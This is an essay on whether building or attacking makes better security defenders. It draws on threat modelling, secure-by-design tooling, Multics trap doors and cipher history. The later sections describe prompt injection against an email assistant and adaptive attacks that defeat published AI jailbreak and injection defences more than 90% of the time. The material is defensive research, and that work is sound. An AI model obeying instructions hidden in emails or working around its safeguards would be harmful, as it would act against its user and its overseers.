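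Everyone would then build a new program of a kind that no group had practised on. Professional testers who didn't know which group had built which program would spend equal time attacking each one. Because building is only part of defence, participants would also act as a blue team and search a system's records for signs of an intruder. They would also attack some unfamiliar programs, so that the researchers could compare how much attack training helps with defence and how much defence training helps with attack. The researchers would still count dropouts in their original groups, since a course that drives away its weaker students would otherwise look better than it was.

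The necessary size depends on how small a benefit is worth detecting. If the scores varied as much as they did on Mink's practical test, about 70 people in each group would be enough to detect a one-point difference reliably. That is feasible for a few universities working together. (AI researchers have an easier task, since they can train copies of the same model with and without practice in attacking.)

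The slogan would gain real support if the attack group built more secure programs or caught more intruders than the group that spent the same hours building. If the building group did better at defence and nearly as well at attack, teachers would have a strong reason to start with building. The mixed group might beat both, as Mink's recommendation implies. The researchers should repeat the tests a year later with new kinds of system and record who is still working in security, because a small advantage at the end of a course would matter much less than a lasting one.

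## Can defenders do without the attacker's point of view?

Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's product teams look for security problems in their designs, thinks most engineers should stop trying to think like attackers. In *Think Like An Attacker?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he argues that they don't know what matters to attackers or how attackers approach problems. He compares the advice to telling people to think like a professional chef. Most people don't know how to plan a menu or cook a hundred dinners in an hour, and they don't learn how from being told to think like a chef. He accepts that the phrase may be useful to a small group of experts.

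Defenders who try to think like attackers may get it wrong. In a later post, *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake*, Shostack cites President Obama's remark that Libya was more divided by tribe than American analysts had expected. Those analysts had billions of dollars and were studying a society that wasn't trying to hide. A programmer guessing at the priorities of a foreign hacking unit has fewer resources and less information, and may end up defending against an attacker who thinks like a programmer.

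Shostack once used the phrase "think like an attacker" himself. In 2006 a Microsoft developer objected that he had no idea how an attacker thought, and that if Shostack expected him to read a book about it, Shostack could write the product's features in the meantime. Shostack now starts from the design of the software, which its engineers already know.

One reader, Ryan Russell, objected that people who go into catering have to learn to think like chefs, and that developers can learn about attackers too. Shostack replied that most software engineers had not even begun to learn, however often he told them to, so he looked for advice that would work better. Russell conceded much of this. He thought that anyone could teach an individual programmer to think like an attacker, but that this tends to fail with programmers in general.

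This is an argument about what busy people can manage. It doesn't show that an attacker's point of view is useless to someone who has it.

### Ranum's objection to "penetrate and patch"

Marcus Ranum, an early designer of firewalls, made a broader criticism in his 2005 essay "The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security". One of the six is "penetrate and patch", which he described in an article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, as finding a bug, fixing it, and then finding and fixing another. According to a summary of the essay on the programming blog Coding Horror, his reason is that security starts from the inside. The earlier arithmetic about the email assistant supports him, since a builder who removed 38 of its 40 flaws still lost slightly more often than not.

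Ranum's list also includes "enumerating badness", which means listing everything harmful and blocking whatever is on the list. Coding Horror accepts such blocklists for spot fixes but considers them fatally flawed as a main defence. One example is a filter for suspicious phrases in emails. With a rule that the assistant may write only to existing contacts, the builder instead lists what is allowed and the system refuses everything else.

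Ranum was just as hostile to the prestige of hacking. He compared buying hackers' books and paying them for penetration tests to scattering breadcrumbs to get rid of cockroaches, in a passage that a reader quoted on Schneier on Security (2005). The comparison holds only if paying authorised testers produces more intruders, and the passage gives no evidence that it does. His case against relying on repairs doesn't depend on the comparison. The essay nevertheless became a standard citation against penetration testing, according to a reply from Errata Security, *Why the "Penetrate and Patch" idea is not only great, but also essential* (2008).

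### Four questions about the email assistant

Shostack's alternative is a structured form of threat modelling. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* reduces it to four questions:

- What is the team building?
- What can go wrong?
- How will the team deal with each problem?
- Has it done all this well enough?

The builders of the email assistant describe what they are working on by drawing a diagram of how data moves through it. The diagram contains two outside parties (the user and a stranger who sends mail), two processes (the assistant and the tool that sends mail) and one data store (the mailbox). Six flows connect them: the user's requests, the assistant's answers, mail arriving in the mailbox, mail passing from the mailbox to the assistant, the assistant's commands to the sending tool, and outgoing mail. The builders also write down their assumptions,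 for example that a stranger can put any text in an email.

To work out what can go wrong, defenders can use STRIDE, a list of six threat types that Microsoft developed and named after the types' initials.

| Threat type | Meaning | Example with the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A stranger writes as the user's manager, and the assistant treats the message as genuine |
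| Tampering | Changing something without permission | Someone alters the assistant's standing instructions |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | The user denies having asked for a reply, and no record shows who did |
| Information disclosure | Giving information to someone who shouldn't see it | The assistant quotes a private message in its answer to a stranger |
| Denial of service | Using up the resources a service needs | A flood of very long emails exhausts the assistant's daily allowance |
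| Elevation of privilege | Doing something one has no permission to do | A stranger gets the assistant to send mail in the user's name |

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) lists which of the six threats apply to each part of a diagram, so the builders can skip the rest. Spoofing and repudiation apply to outside parties, tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to flows and stores, and all six apply to processes. For the email assistant, that makes 2 × 2 + 7 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 37 questions, which a small team could get through in an afternoon or two.

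Someone who has never attacked anything can answer most of these questions. Asking about repudiation, for instance, reveals that the diagram contains no record of what the assistant did, which the blue team will need. The builders then choose remedies, such as logging each request alongside the emails the assistant had read, limiting how much mail it reads from one sender, and asking the user to approve any message to a new address. Finally, they check that the diagram matches the finished system and that each threat has a test.

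Elevation of privilege is harder. The diagram shows a path from the stranger through the mailbox and the assistant to the sending tool, so the builders will ask whether a stranger could use it. If they assume that the model can distinguish the user's instructions from the contents of an email, they will answer no. To answer correctly, they need to know that prompt injection works, though they don't need to be able to write an injection themselves. They could also miss the email worm that NIST describes, because their diagram stops at outgoing mail and the worm spreads through the recipients' assistants.

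In a comment on the Shostack + Friends Blog, John Kelsey wrote that as a consultant he had often seen designers overlook attacks on their own systems. They knew their systems well and usually liked them, so they spent their time thinking of reasons why attacks were impossible. Kelsey found major problems just by sitting down with a designer and repeatedly asking why he couldn't do one thing or another. The designer often knew enough to find the attack but hadn't been looking for one.

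This is probably the best reply to Shostack, but it asks less of engineers than the slogan does. Kelsey wanted designers to start looking for reasons why an attack might work. Shostack's "What can go wrong?" asks them to do the same, and the guide from his company suggests asking whether someone could use the system in an unintended way. (Kelsey also suspected that the full attacker's mindset is a talent that people can develop but probably not create, which would help Shostack's case.)

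### How much people miss with a checklist

Threat modelling has been better studied than most security advice, with mixed results. Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, ten teams analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. The students had taken an introductory security course, and they used STRIDE's published checklists, which break each threat type into more specific threats. Two experts then judged every threat the teams reported.

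The average team identified 21 threats correctly, reported five false ones and missed 39. On average, 19% of the threats a team reported were wrong, and the team missed 64% of those that applied. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version that already had controls on who could log in and what they could do. Of the threats these teams reported, 24% were wrong, and they missed 69% of those that applied. The first ten teams found 1.8 correct threats an hour, excluding the time they spent writing them up.

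Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its part of the system, while the other nine found about 29% on average. Teams that rated the search as more difficult found more threats, but teams that spent longer did not. The researchers suspected that many students had no idea how much they had missed, so a checklist can make beginners overconfident.

The study is limited evidence against Shostack, even though participants missed two thirds of the threats, because it had no comparison group. Experienced attackers, or students told to think like attackers, might have missed more in the same system. The participants were also beginners. Larry Osterman, a Microsoft engineer whom Shostack quotes, thought that even sitting in a room and wondering what the bad guys might do was far better than nothing. But he objected that not everyone can adopt the mindset,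 and that people make avoidable mistakes without a structure.

The third-year students provide some evidence that STRIDE helped them. When they wrote security requirements before using it, for who could log in and what each person could do, all four teams neglected the login requirements, although their teachers had explicitly asked for them. None mentioned permission to delete information. After using STRIDE, the teams asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. They also considered how customers could be sure they were dealing with the real publisher. Some of this improvement may have come from having a second try, and four teams is a very small sample.

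Other experiments have compared versions of the method. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, had 45 students examine either each element of a diagram or each interaction between elements. They found no significant difference in the students' accuracy or productivity, but couldn't show that the two versions were equivalent. The students who used the interaction version did slightly better, if anything, although Shostack's textbook had described it as too complex to use without a reference chart.

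An industrial case study gives more support to attacker thinking. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, compared a technique that considers risk from the start with one that leaves risk until the end. Participants using the risk-first technique developed detailed attack scenarios, discussed their feasibility, and found twice as many high-priority threats. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The researchers saw no difference in the rate at which the groups found high-priority threats, so the extra time may explain part of the gap. The techniques also differed in ways other than imagining attacks.

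More important for the slogan, Scandariato and colleagues' study measures how well people use existing knowledge about attacks, and can't show whether they would find anything new. The experts counted a threat as correct only if they could relate it to an entry in the checklists, and a missed threat was an entry that nobody had reported. A student who invented a new kind of attack would apparently have been marked as reporting a false threat.

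### Taking the mistake away from the programmer

Even a complete list of threats leaves the builder with many separate problems to fix. *Secure by design* means building a system so that a whole class of vulnerability cannot occur, for example in its database queries.

A program usually requests data from a database in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website lets customers search by surname, and a careless programmer joins the customer's text to the rest of the query. The database has no way to distinguish the customer's text from the programmer's, so a customer who types fragments of SQL can change what the query does and perhaps read everyone's orders. This is called SQL injection, and like prompt injection, it works because commands and data are mixed together. A parameterised query keeps them separate. The programmer sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the surname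 separately, and the database treats whatever fills the gap as a surname.

Programmers still have to remember to write queries this way. Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, argues that they will sometimes forget, no matter how good their training is. In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), he describes a programmer who notices that a program never releases some of the memory it uses, and adds a line to release it. Code elsewhere, which the programmer has never seen, still uses that memory, so the fix creates a vulnerability in a part of the program that nobody changed. Official guidance correctly tells programmers not to use memory after releasing it, but this is little help.

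A large program can contain thousands of places where such a mistake is possible, and testing finds only some of the mistakes. Kern therefore treats the chance of making one as a hazard in the programmer's working environment, which toolmakers should remove. At Google, the function that queries one of the main databases accepts only a special type of value instead of ordinary text. Programmers can create this value only from trusted pieces, such as text written into the program itself. If someone tries to paste a customer's surname into the query, the program won't compile, so the protection works even if the programmer has never heard of SQL injection.

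Kern reports that SQL injection is now "essentially a nonissue" in Google's internal code. Google has used the same approach against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in another person's browser. A large application such as Gmail used to have tens of these flaws a year. Ten years later, in 2024, the total across all the applications built on the safer tools was in the low single digits. These are Google's own figures, and Google has the resources to rebuild its tools more easily than most companies can.

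Some part of the system still has to perform risky operations. Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, recommends enclosing each one in a small module that is safe however other programmers use it, so that experts have to check only the module. For example, if a program asks for the eleventh item in a list of ten, C may read whatever is next in memory, whereas a list in Rust checks the number first and rejects the request. Kern borrowed the idea from formal verification, but relies mostly on the programming language's ordinary checks.

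Rust and other memory-safe languages remove the largest class of these mistakes, as the programming contest results suggested. Google has tested this on a much larger scale in Android, its phone operating system. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years (Google, 2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) gives the latest figures, from November 2025, which put the share below 20% for the first time. The number of memory-safety flaws fell too, so the 
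share did not shrink only because other flaws became more common. Google counted 223 in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to the blog of ThreatDown, a security company.

Vander Stoep also estimates about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Android's C and C++ code, compared with 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw, caught by Google before release, in about five million lines. One flaw is too few for a precise estimate, and if such flaws turn up at random, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million lines. That is still about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. People have probably had longer to search the older code, which would exaggerate the gap, though hardly by a factor of hundreds.

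A safer language can save developers work, even if it seemed a disadvantage in the contest, where the teams that used C and C++ gained points for speed. At Google, Rust changes took about 25% less time to review than C++ changes, and programmers had to reverse medium and large ones about a quarter as often. The developer who swore at Shostack would be much easier to persuade if better security also saved work.

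### Someone had to notice the attack first

The obvious reply is that programmers who use these tools still depend on the attacker's point of view, because somebody else has already done the attacker thinking. STRIDE's checklists record known attacks, and Google's special type for database queries exists because people learned that a customer's text could be run as a command.

A recent change to Google's phones illustrates this. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for vulnerabilities, broke into the Pixel's modem over the internet. Jacobs reports in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* that the team catalogued more than two dozen flaws in modems of that type, 18 of them severe. Fixing them left the underlying code as complex and exposed as before, as Ranum would have predicted. In April 2026, Google announced that it had added a component written in Rust to the Pixel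 10's modem to read the replies that turn internet names into addresses, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*. The attackers helped show that the modem was worth protecting, and the builders removed a class of flaw from one of its most exposed parts.

A good design can still block attacks that nobody has imagined if they belong to a class it rules out, as the rule about existing contacts does. But it doesn't protect against a class of attack that the builder never considered. Somebody has to notice that class, and a list of known threats is unlikely to be enough for that.

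All of this supports the claim that the profession needs the attacker's point of view, but only a much weaker claim about each defender. Kern says that a small team at Google maintains the safe tools for many thousands of web developers. That team has to understand attacks in detail, while the developers mostly need to use the tools and not bypass them. This division of labour fits Padmos's view that different roles need different attitudes. Blue team members need to know what intruders do, as Shostack accepts, but they can learn much of it as facts. The guide from Shostack's company recommends studying the usual stages of an attack, from delivering an exploit to acting on the attacker's objective.

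The weaker claim applies best where safe tools already exist. Developers of a shop's website can rely on parameterised queries, but developers of an email assistant have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from information inside the model. Until one exists, each team building such an assistant should involve someone who knows how prompt injection works, either as a member or as a consultant, before deciding what the assistant may do without asking.

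## What did people who broke computers and ciphers go on to build?

In 1972 and 1973 two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, broke into Multics, a shared computer system with an unusually good reputation for security. Both later worked on systems meant to withstand such attacks. They described the break-ins in *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) and looked back on them in *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002).

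Security had been a goal of Multics since 1965, because people with conflicting interests would share the same machine. The Air Force wanted a Multics system in the Pentagon for users with different security clearances. Keeping separate computers for separate levels of secrecy was costing it perhaps $100 million a year. But Honeywell, which made Multics, at first turned down a project to improve its security because it considered the system secure enough already. Karger and Schell set out to show that the system was not secure enough.

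They did so cheaply. Karger and Schell put the cost at no more than 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. They found flaws in the hardware, the software and the procedures for running the system. They could forge another user's identity, get at the password file and alter the dates that would have revealed their changes. They rehearsed on a Multics at an Air Force research centre, because crashing the one at MIT would have given them away. (They crashed it twice anyway, through typing errors.)

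In their view, a recent computer science graduate could have done the same after nine months as a Multics programmer. That experience matters because both men had worked on Multics at MIT, Schell as a doctoral student and Karger as an undergraduate. Like the New York students and most of the contest teams, they built before they attacked, and they later returned to building.

Karger and Schell also planted trap doors, which are hidden ways back into a system. One of them stayed dormant until someone supplied a 72-bit password. A tester guessing a million passwords a second would need about 75 million years, on average, to find it. They then put a harmless change, which could have held a trap door, into the software for Honeywell's next machine, and the company shipped it to every customer, including the Pentagon. Their 1974 report hinted at the change, but nobody found it until about a year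 later, when an audit at General Motors turned up an odd error. (According to one page on Multicians, a website about the system, nobody ever found a back door in that machine, but Karger and Schell cite another page on the same site that describes the General Motors discovery.)

### A part small enough to check

Karger and Schell concluded that patching could not make Multics safe, and Ranum later argued the same about software in general. Expert attackers can show that a system has flaws, but not that none remain. Trap doors make this worse, because fixing the flaw an intruder used to get in doesn't remove a trap door they left behind.

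They wanted to rebuild Multics around a *security kernel*, a small part of the operating system that decides whether each program may use each piece of data. It had to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every attempt to use data goes through it.
- It is small enough for someone to prove it correct.

An attacker can change the kernel's decisions if the first condition fails, or bypass the kernel if the second fails. Without the third, no one can know that the other two hold. Experts have to check only the kernel, as with the small modules that Kern recommends.

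An Air Force panel had proposed the idea before the Multics study, and one purpose of the study was to find out whether it was practical there. The panel had drawn on break-ins to other systems, so attackers had already shown why a new design was necessary. Karger and Schell added evidence that even the best available system had the same problem.

They had more success with a less ambitious plan. Honeywell added labels to Multics that recorded how secret each file was and what each user could see. It shipped the labels to all its customers, so programs written for Multics had to work with them. Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* reports that research led by Schell also produced explicit models of the government's rules for secret documents. In 1985 the improved Multics earned a B2 rating from the US government, two classes below the highest, A1.

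The kernel version never appeared. Honeywell, MIT, the Air Force and the research organisation MITRE had begun work on one, but in August 1976 the Air Force command in charge ordered an end to all Air Force work on computer security. Karger and Schell thought the project had been going well and had cost little.

Karger went on to work on a kernel for the VAX, a popular computer. It was designed to meet A1 while still running the existing operating system and its programs. Schell worked on GEMSOS, a kernel that received an A1 rating and was used on the open internet to manage the security of private networks. The two projects showed that the approach they had recommended in 1974 could work.

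They also pointed out in 1974 that a compiler could insert a trap door into every program it translated, including new versions of itself, so checking the source code would not reveal it. The A1 standard required developers to keep their compiler under strict control for this reason. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, later built such a compiler and credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document".

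The attackers had built what they said they would, but the market mostly ignored it, and few other builders followed. By 2002, Karger and Schell thought that computer security had got worse. Vendors told them that customers wouldn't pay for high security, and customers said that nobody had offered it to them. A security module for Linux, with its example policy, was nearly three times the size of the entire core of Multics in 1973, not counting Linux itself. Karger and Schell were hardly neutral, though, since their own kernels were among the alternatives they recommended.

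### Schneier's advice to cipher designers

Cryptographers have made it a rule of their profession that people should learn to break ciphers before designing them. In an open memo to amateurs in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) wrote that he saw about two new amateur ciphers every week and that hardly any were likely to be secure. Anyone can design a cipher that they can't break themselves, but it is hard to design one that nobody else can break after years of trying. Only years of expert attacks can show that a designer has succeeded. He therefore advised amateurs to break old ciphers for practice, then break some that nobody had broken and publish the results, before designing their own.

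Schneier's main example was Twofish, his team's entry in the competition to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). He said anyone could have designed something like it, and that its strength came from more than 1,000 hours of analysis, much of it spent breaking simplified versions. He didn't think the team could have done that work, or trusted the results, without having broken many other ciphers.

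He also told of an amateur who kept bringing a cryptographer slightly altered versions of a broken cipher. The amateur never came back after the cryptographer finally put three envelopes on the table, each containing a different attack, and told him to read one and find the other two before returning.

Some of Schneier's advice is about getting noticed rather than about skill. Good cryptographers have little time and prefer to study designs by people they respect. Conferences reject most designs by unknowns but accept their attacks on other ciphers. Publishing attacks would therefore make sense for a newcomer even if it taught nothing about design. Schneier also conceded that amateurs occasionally design strong ciphers.

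### How an attack becomes a design rule

*Differential cryptanalysis* is an attack on ciphers in which the attacker compares two encrypted messages. The attacker first gets someone to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way. The cipher combines both with the same secret key, which cancels out of the difference between them:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here a and b are the messages, k is the key, and ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. The attacker can therefore try to follow the difference through the cipher without knowing the key.

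The attacker's main obstacle is the cipher's *S-boxes*, tables that replace one group of bits with another. The same input difference can produce several output differences, so the attacker has to guess which one will occur. An S-box is *active* when the two messages differ in the bits that reach it, and each active S-box requires another guess. If the attacker encrypts enough pairs of messages, some may follow the predicted path, or *trail*, through nearly the whole cipher, and those pairs reveal information about the key.

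#### DES

Researchers outside government and industry published this attack around 1990. Their best version needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, too many to be practical, to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed and the US government had adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained why DES had held up. He had been on the IBM team, which already knew about the attack in 1974 and had designed the cipher's S-boxes to resist it.

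The team's rules allowed a given input difference to produce the same output difference in at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs, so the attacker wins each bet with a probability of at most 1/4. Other rules spread differences around, so that a trail would meet at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round on average. (A cipher repeats the same few steps in rounds, and DES has 16 of them.)

After talking to the National Security Agency, IBM kept its reasons for the design of DES secret, because publishing them would have revealed a powerful attack. Many people suspected that the secrecy hid a trap door. Other designers had to learn about the attack on their own, and FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, was broken by the same kind of attack. Coppersmith admits to strong opinions about DES, but the published attack supports his account, because it needed so many messages to break DES.

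#### AES

Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, two Belgian cryptographers, backed the defence with a proof. Their cipher Rijndael won the competition in 2000 and became AES. *The Rijndael Block Cipher* (Daemen and Rijmen, 1999) shows that any four-round trail has at least 25 active S-boxes.

The standard version of the cipher arranges 16 bytes in four columns of four. Each round replaces every byte using an S-box, moves the bytes of each column into different columns, mixes the bytes within each column, and adds part of the key. The designers chose the mixing step so that if two messages differ in a column, the number of differing bytes before mixing plus the number after is at least five. An attacker tracking a difference in one byte of a column must therefore track differences in all four after mixing.

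Because the bytes of a column move to different columns, a minimum of five also applies to columns. A trail over four rounds has at least five active columns, counted after the first and third rounds. Each accounts for at least five active bytes, so the trail has at least 5 × 5 = 25 active S-boxes.

For each of them, the attacker wins the bet with a probability of at most 4/256, or 2⁻⁶. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole trail:

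(2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰

The cipher has 2¹²⁸ possible input blocks, which make 2¹²⁷ pairs with any given difference. Even an attacker who had encrypted every block could expect only 2¹²⁷ × 2⁻¹⁵⁰ = 2⁻²³ pairs to follow the four-round trail, which is about one chance in eight million of finding a single pair. Rijndael with a 128-bit key has ten rounds.

The figure depends on the assumption that the S-boxes are independent, and it applies to only one trail at a time, although many trails can begin and end with the same differences. Later cryptographers proved a weaker bound of about 2⁻⁹⁶ over four rounds for all such trails together.

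The proof also doesn't rule out other kinds of attack. Daemen and Rijmen had helped develop one, the Square attack, against an earlier cipher of their own. It works on a six-round version of Rijndael, which has two more rounds than the proof needs. They knew of no attack on seven or more rounds that was better than trying every key, so they added four rounds to the six as a safety margin.

They took the core of the S-box from work by the mathematician Kaisa Nyberg, and added a further step because the core's simple algebra might have helped a different kind of attacker. They published their reasons for each choice and argued that the structure left too little freedom to hide a trap door. Anyone who still suspected the S-box could replace it.

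#### Panama and Keccak

Daemen's next well-known attack was on his own work. In 1998 he and Craig Clapp had presented Panama, which could both encrypt data and serve as a hash function. A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, and finding two files with the same fingerprint should be practically impossible. For a 256-bit fingerprint like Panama's, a general search for such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

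*Producing Collisions for PANAMA* (2001), by Rijmen, Van Rompay, Preneel and a fourth colleague, reduced this to 2⁸², still too many to carry out. *Producing Collisions for Panama, Instantaneously* (2007), by Daemen and Van Assche, reduced it to 2⁶, or 64, evaluations of Panama's central function. Their attack did not affect Panama's use for encryption.

Daemen and Gilles Van Assche were also two of the four designers of Keccak, a hash function that NIST chose in 2012 for its SHA-3 standard. Daemen may have learned to build by breaking, but knowing about attacks did not reliably make his designs secure. He already knew a great deal about them when he designed Rijndael, which became a world standard, and, at about the same time, Panama, a hash function that he could later break in a moment.

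### What the attackers did differently

In each case, experience of attacks led people to trust less. Karger and Schell wanted security to depend on a small kernel instead of an entire operating system. They also stated their assumptions, judging the improved Multics suitable only for a closed environment, where every user was cleared to see at least Secret documents and could be presumed not to be malicious. Daemen and Rijmen likewise listed the attacks they had considered and how many rounds each could reach.

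Cryptographers also came to rely on public testing. The secrecy around DES had made people suspicious of a sound design, but the AES competition invited everyone to attack the entries. Karger and Schell had complained in 1974 that managers of systems with known weaknesses suppressed the details, which did little to stop a skilled intruder and delayed a proper solution.

Public testing works well for ciphers because they are short enough for an outsider to study in full. It is much less reassuring for a large operating system, where testers can miss a trap door that stays inactive until someone enters its password. When officials in Florida proposed asking student hackers to test voting machines, Karger and Schell called such tests "utterly useless" against this kind of trap door, though they still thought penetration tests were useful for finding some flaws to repair.

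A person can learn these habits without a career in attacking. Jerome Saltzer, who helped design Multics, set out five principles behind its protections in Saltzer (1974) and ended the paper with the weaknesses he knew about. The builders also kept a running list of unfixed flaws. Saltzer sent the latest version, *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974), to 19 people, including Schell.

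### The designs nobody remembers

All these stories are open to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a method only by its successes. People remember the codebreaker who designed a standard, but are less likely to remember those whose designs failed or to ask whether the designer of a successful system had ever attacked anything.

In cryptography, the bias comes from how experts choose which ciphers to study. Suppose that amateurs design 1,000 ciphers and known codebreakers design 100, and that one in ten is strong in both groups, so experience of attacking makes no difference. There are 100 strong ciphers by amateurs and 10 by codebreakers. If experts examine 1% of the amateurs' designs and 90% of the codebreakers', they will trust one cipher by an amateur and nine by codebreakers. Codebreakers would then have designed nine tenths of the trusted ciphers, which would seem to support Schneier's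 maxim even though it was false.

Schneier's experience is still some evidence, because he and his colleagues had examined many amateur designs and found most of them weak. But besides having no record of attacks, many of those amateurs had probably never studied ciphers, and some years of reading might have helped them as much as practice at breaking ciphers.

Some people who knew how to attack still built systems that failed. Panama is one example, and DES is a partial one. Its designers anticipated an attack that outsiders took more than a decade to publish, yet DES had a 56-bit key. By 1998 Schneier considered that too short for most purposes, since an attacker could use the much simpler method of trying every key.

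Good designs by people not known for attacking systems are also easy to find, and Multics is one. In the published record of Multics flaws, Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows, a common memory error in which a program writes past the space reserved for it. The developers had used PL/I, a language that cuts off text that is too long for its space, and hardware that could prevent data from being run as instructions. They also left the flaws that Karger and Schell exploited, so their record is mixed too, but Multics was already better than its rivals before anyone from the Air Force attacked it.

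A fairer test would compare designs that had received equal scrutiny. The AES competition comes close, because cryptographers attacked all 15 of its original entries in public. Someone could count the attacks each team had published before the competition and see whether the more experienced teams' ciphers lasted longer. Fifteen ciphers is a small sample, though, and nearly all the teams probably had some experience of attacking ciphers.

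Individual design decisions are better evidence than careers, because designers often record their reasons. Rijndael has ten rounds because its designers knew of the Square attack on six rounds. Knowing about the attack improved the cipher, but someone who had only read about it could have added the same four rounds, so the example doesn't show that the designers had to discover it themselves.

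## How has breaking AI defences changed the way new ones are built?

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, built his career on breaking other people's defences for AI models. By his own count he has co-authored more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than everyone else in the field combined. (An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered slightly so that a model misjudges it.)

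In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) says he attacks defences mainly because he enjoys it, and that he sees a defence as a puzzle. He also thinks the work matters, because people can't fix a system if they don't know it is broken, and few others seem to want the job. He was replying to Ben Zhao, a University of Chicago professor who doubted that he cared about improving security. Carlini had broken several defences built by Zhao's group.

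Carlini decides when to publish an attack largely by asking whether anyone can repair the system. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a way to change other students' enrolment and even withdraw them from the university. He kept it to himself because the system's builders had left and students had to use it. He was much quicker to publish when he helped break Glaze, a tool from Zhao's group that adds noise to artists' images to spoil them for AI training. An improved Glaze would not protect images that other people had already downloaded, and any delay would have let more artists rely on the tool.

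He also believes that the best way to learn how a system works is to try to break it, because an attacker has to understand it better than its builder. The attacker does need that understanding of the part that contains the flaw, but may know much less about the rest, which the builder also has to get right.

### Authors who test their own defences

Carlini's main complaint about his field is that people who propose defences test them badly. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) describes how he and three colleagues chose 13 recent defences and broke all of them. Testing had improved in one respect, since ten of the 13 papers at least included an adaptive attack, whereas earlier papers had often shown only that existing attacks failed. But the adaptive attacks were too weak, and the defences failed for much the same reason as those Carlini had broken two years before.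 Some of the papers included long arguments that their defences didn't have this flaw.

He suggests three causes. Strong attacks are hard to devise, especially for machine-learning researchers who don't have the security mindset. Each major conference received between 50 and 100 papers on such defences, too many for the few qualified reviewers. And someone who has spent six months on a defence has little reason to attack it seriously, because a broken defence is hard to publish. Schneier warned amateur cipher designers that anyone can design a cipher they can't break themselves, and the same is true of these defences.

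By 2025 the subject had moved on to jailbreaks and prompt injections. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, thought that testing had become worse than it was a decade earlier, because many authors simply reused a fixed list of old attacks. They took 12 published defences of four kinds:

- extra instructions to the model
- training on known attacks
- separate filters
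- hidden checks that rely on the attacker not knowing some secret

Researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

Testing against a fixed list of attacks can be misleading. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, withstood every attack from a standard list without any added defence, but an automated search that kept adjusting its attacks succeeded in 75% of the same cases. The search's success rate ranged from 47% to 81% across seven added defences, so some of them may have helped a little.

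Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. In 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search tried, at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. Only three contestants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the contestants' advantage therefore came from their number and variety, which fits Anderson's remark that different testers find different bugs. The comparison slightly favours the contestants, because the search ran only once on each scenario.

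The defences may still be useful despite these results. The researchers gave their automated attacks generous conditions, such as feedback on how suspicious a filter had rated each attempt, which a stranger sending emails would rarely get. They also counted a defence as not robust if any adaptive attack beat it. One of the defences, MELON, cut the share of contestants' submissions that succeeded against a Gemini model from 11.1% to 0.4%. Contestants still produced 69 successful attacks on MELON, but they also made many more failed attempts that a blue team could have noticed. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

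Filters can also make a model less useful. PIGuard resisted the search better than the other filters, but let 71% of the attacks through when guarding Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 74% without it.

### A plan that a stranger's email can't change

In the same year, several of these researchers also helped to build CaMeL, a defence that Google DeepMind presented in spring 2025. Five of its ten authors (Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Jamie Hayes, Ilia Shumailov and Andreas Terzis) also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, and Carlini and Tramèr had been breaking defences together for years. Another author was Christoph Kern, a Google engineer known for work on ruling out whole classes of flaw, such as SQL injection.

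Suppose a user asks an email assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL divides this work between two models and an ordinary program, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a plan in a restricted version of Python, with three steps: fetch the latest email, get Bob's address from it, and send the reminder to that address. Because this model never reads the email, nothing in the email can add a fourth step, such as forwarding the user's private messages.

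A second model reads the email and returns an address. It can't send mail or use any other tool, even if the email contains instructions to do so. But a malicious email could still make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

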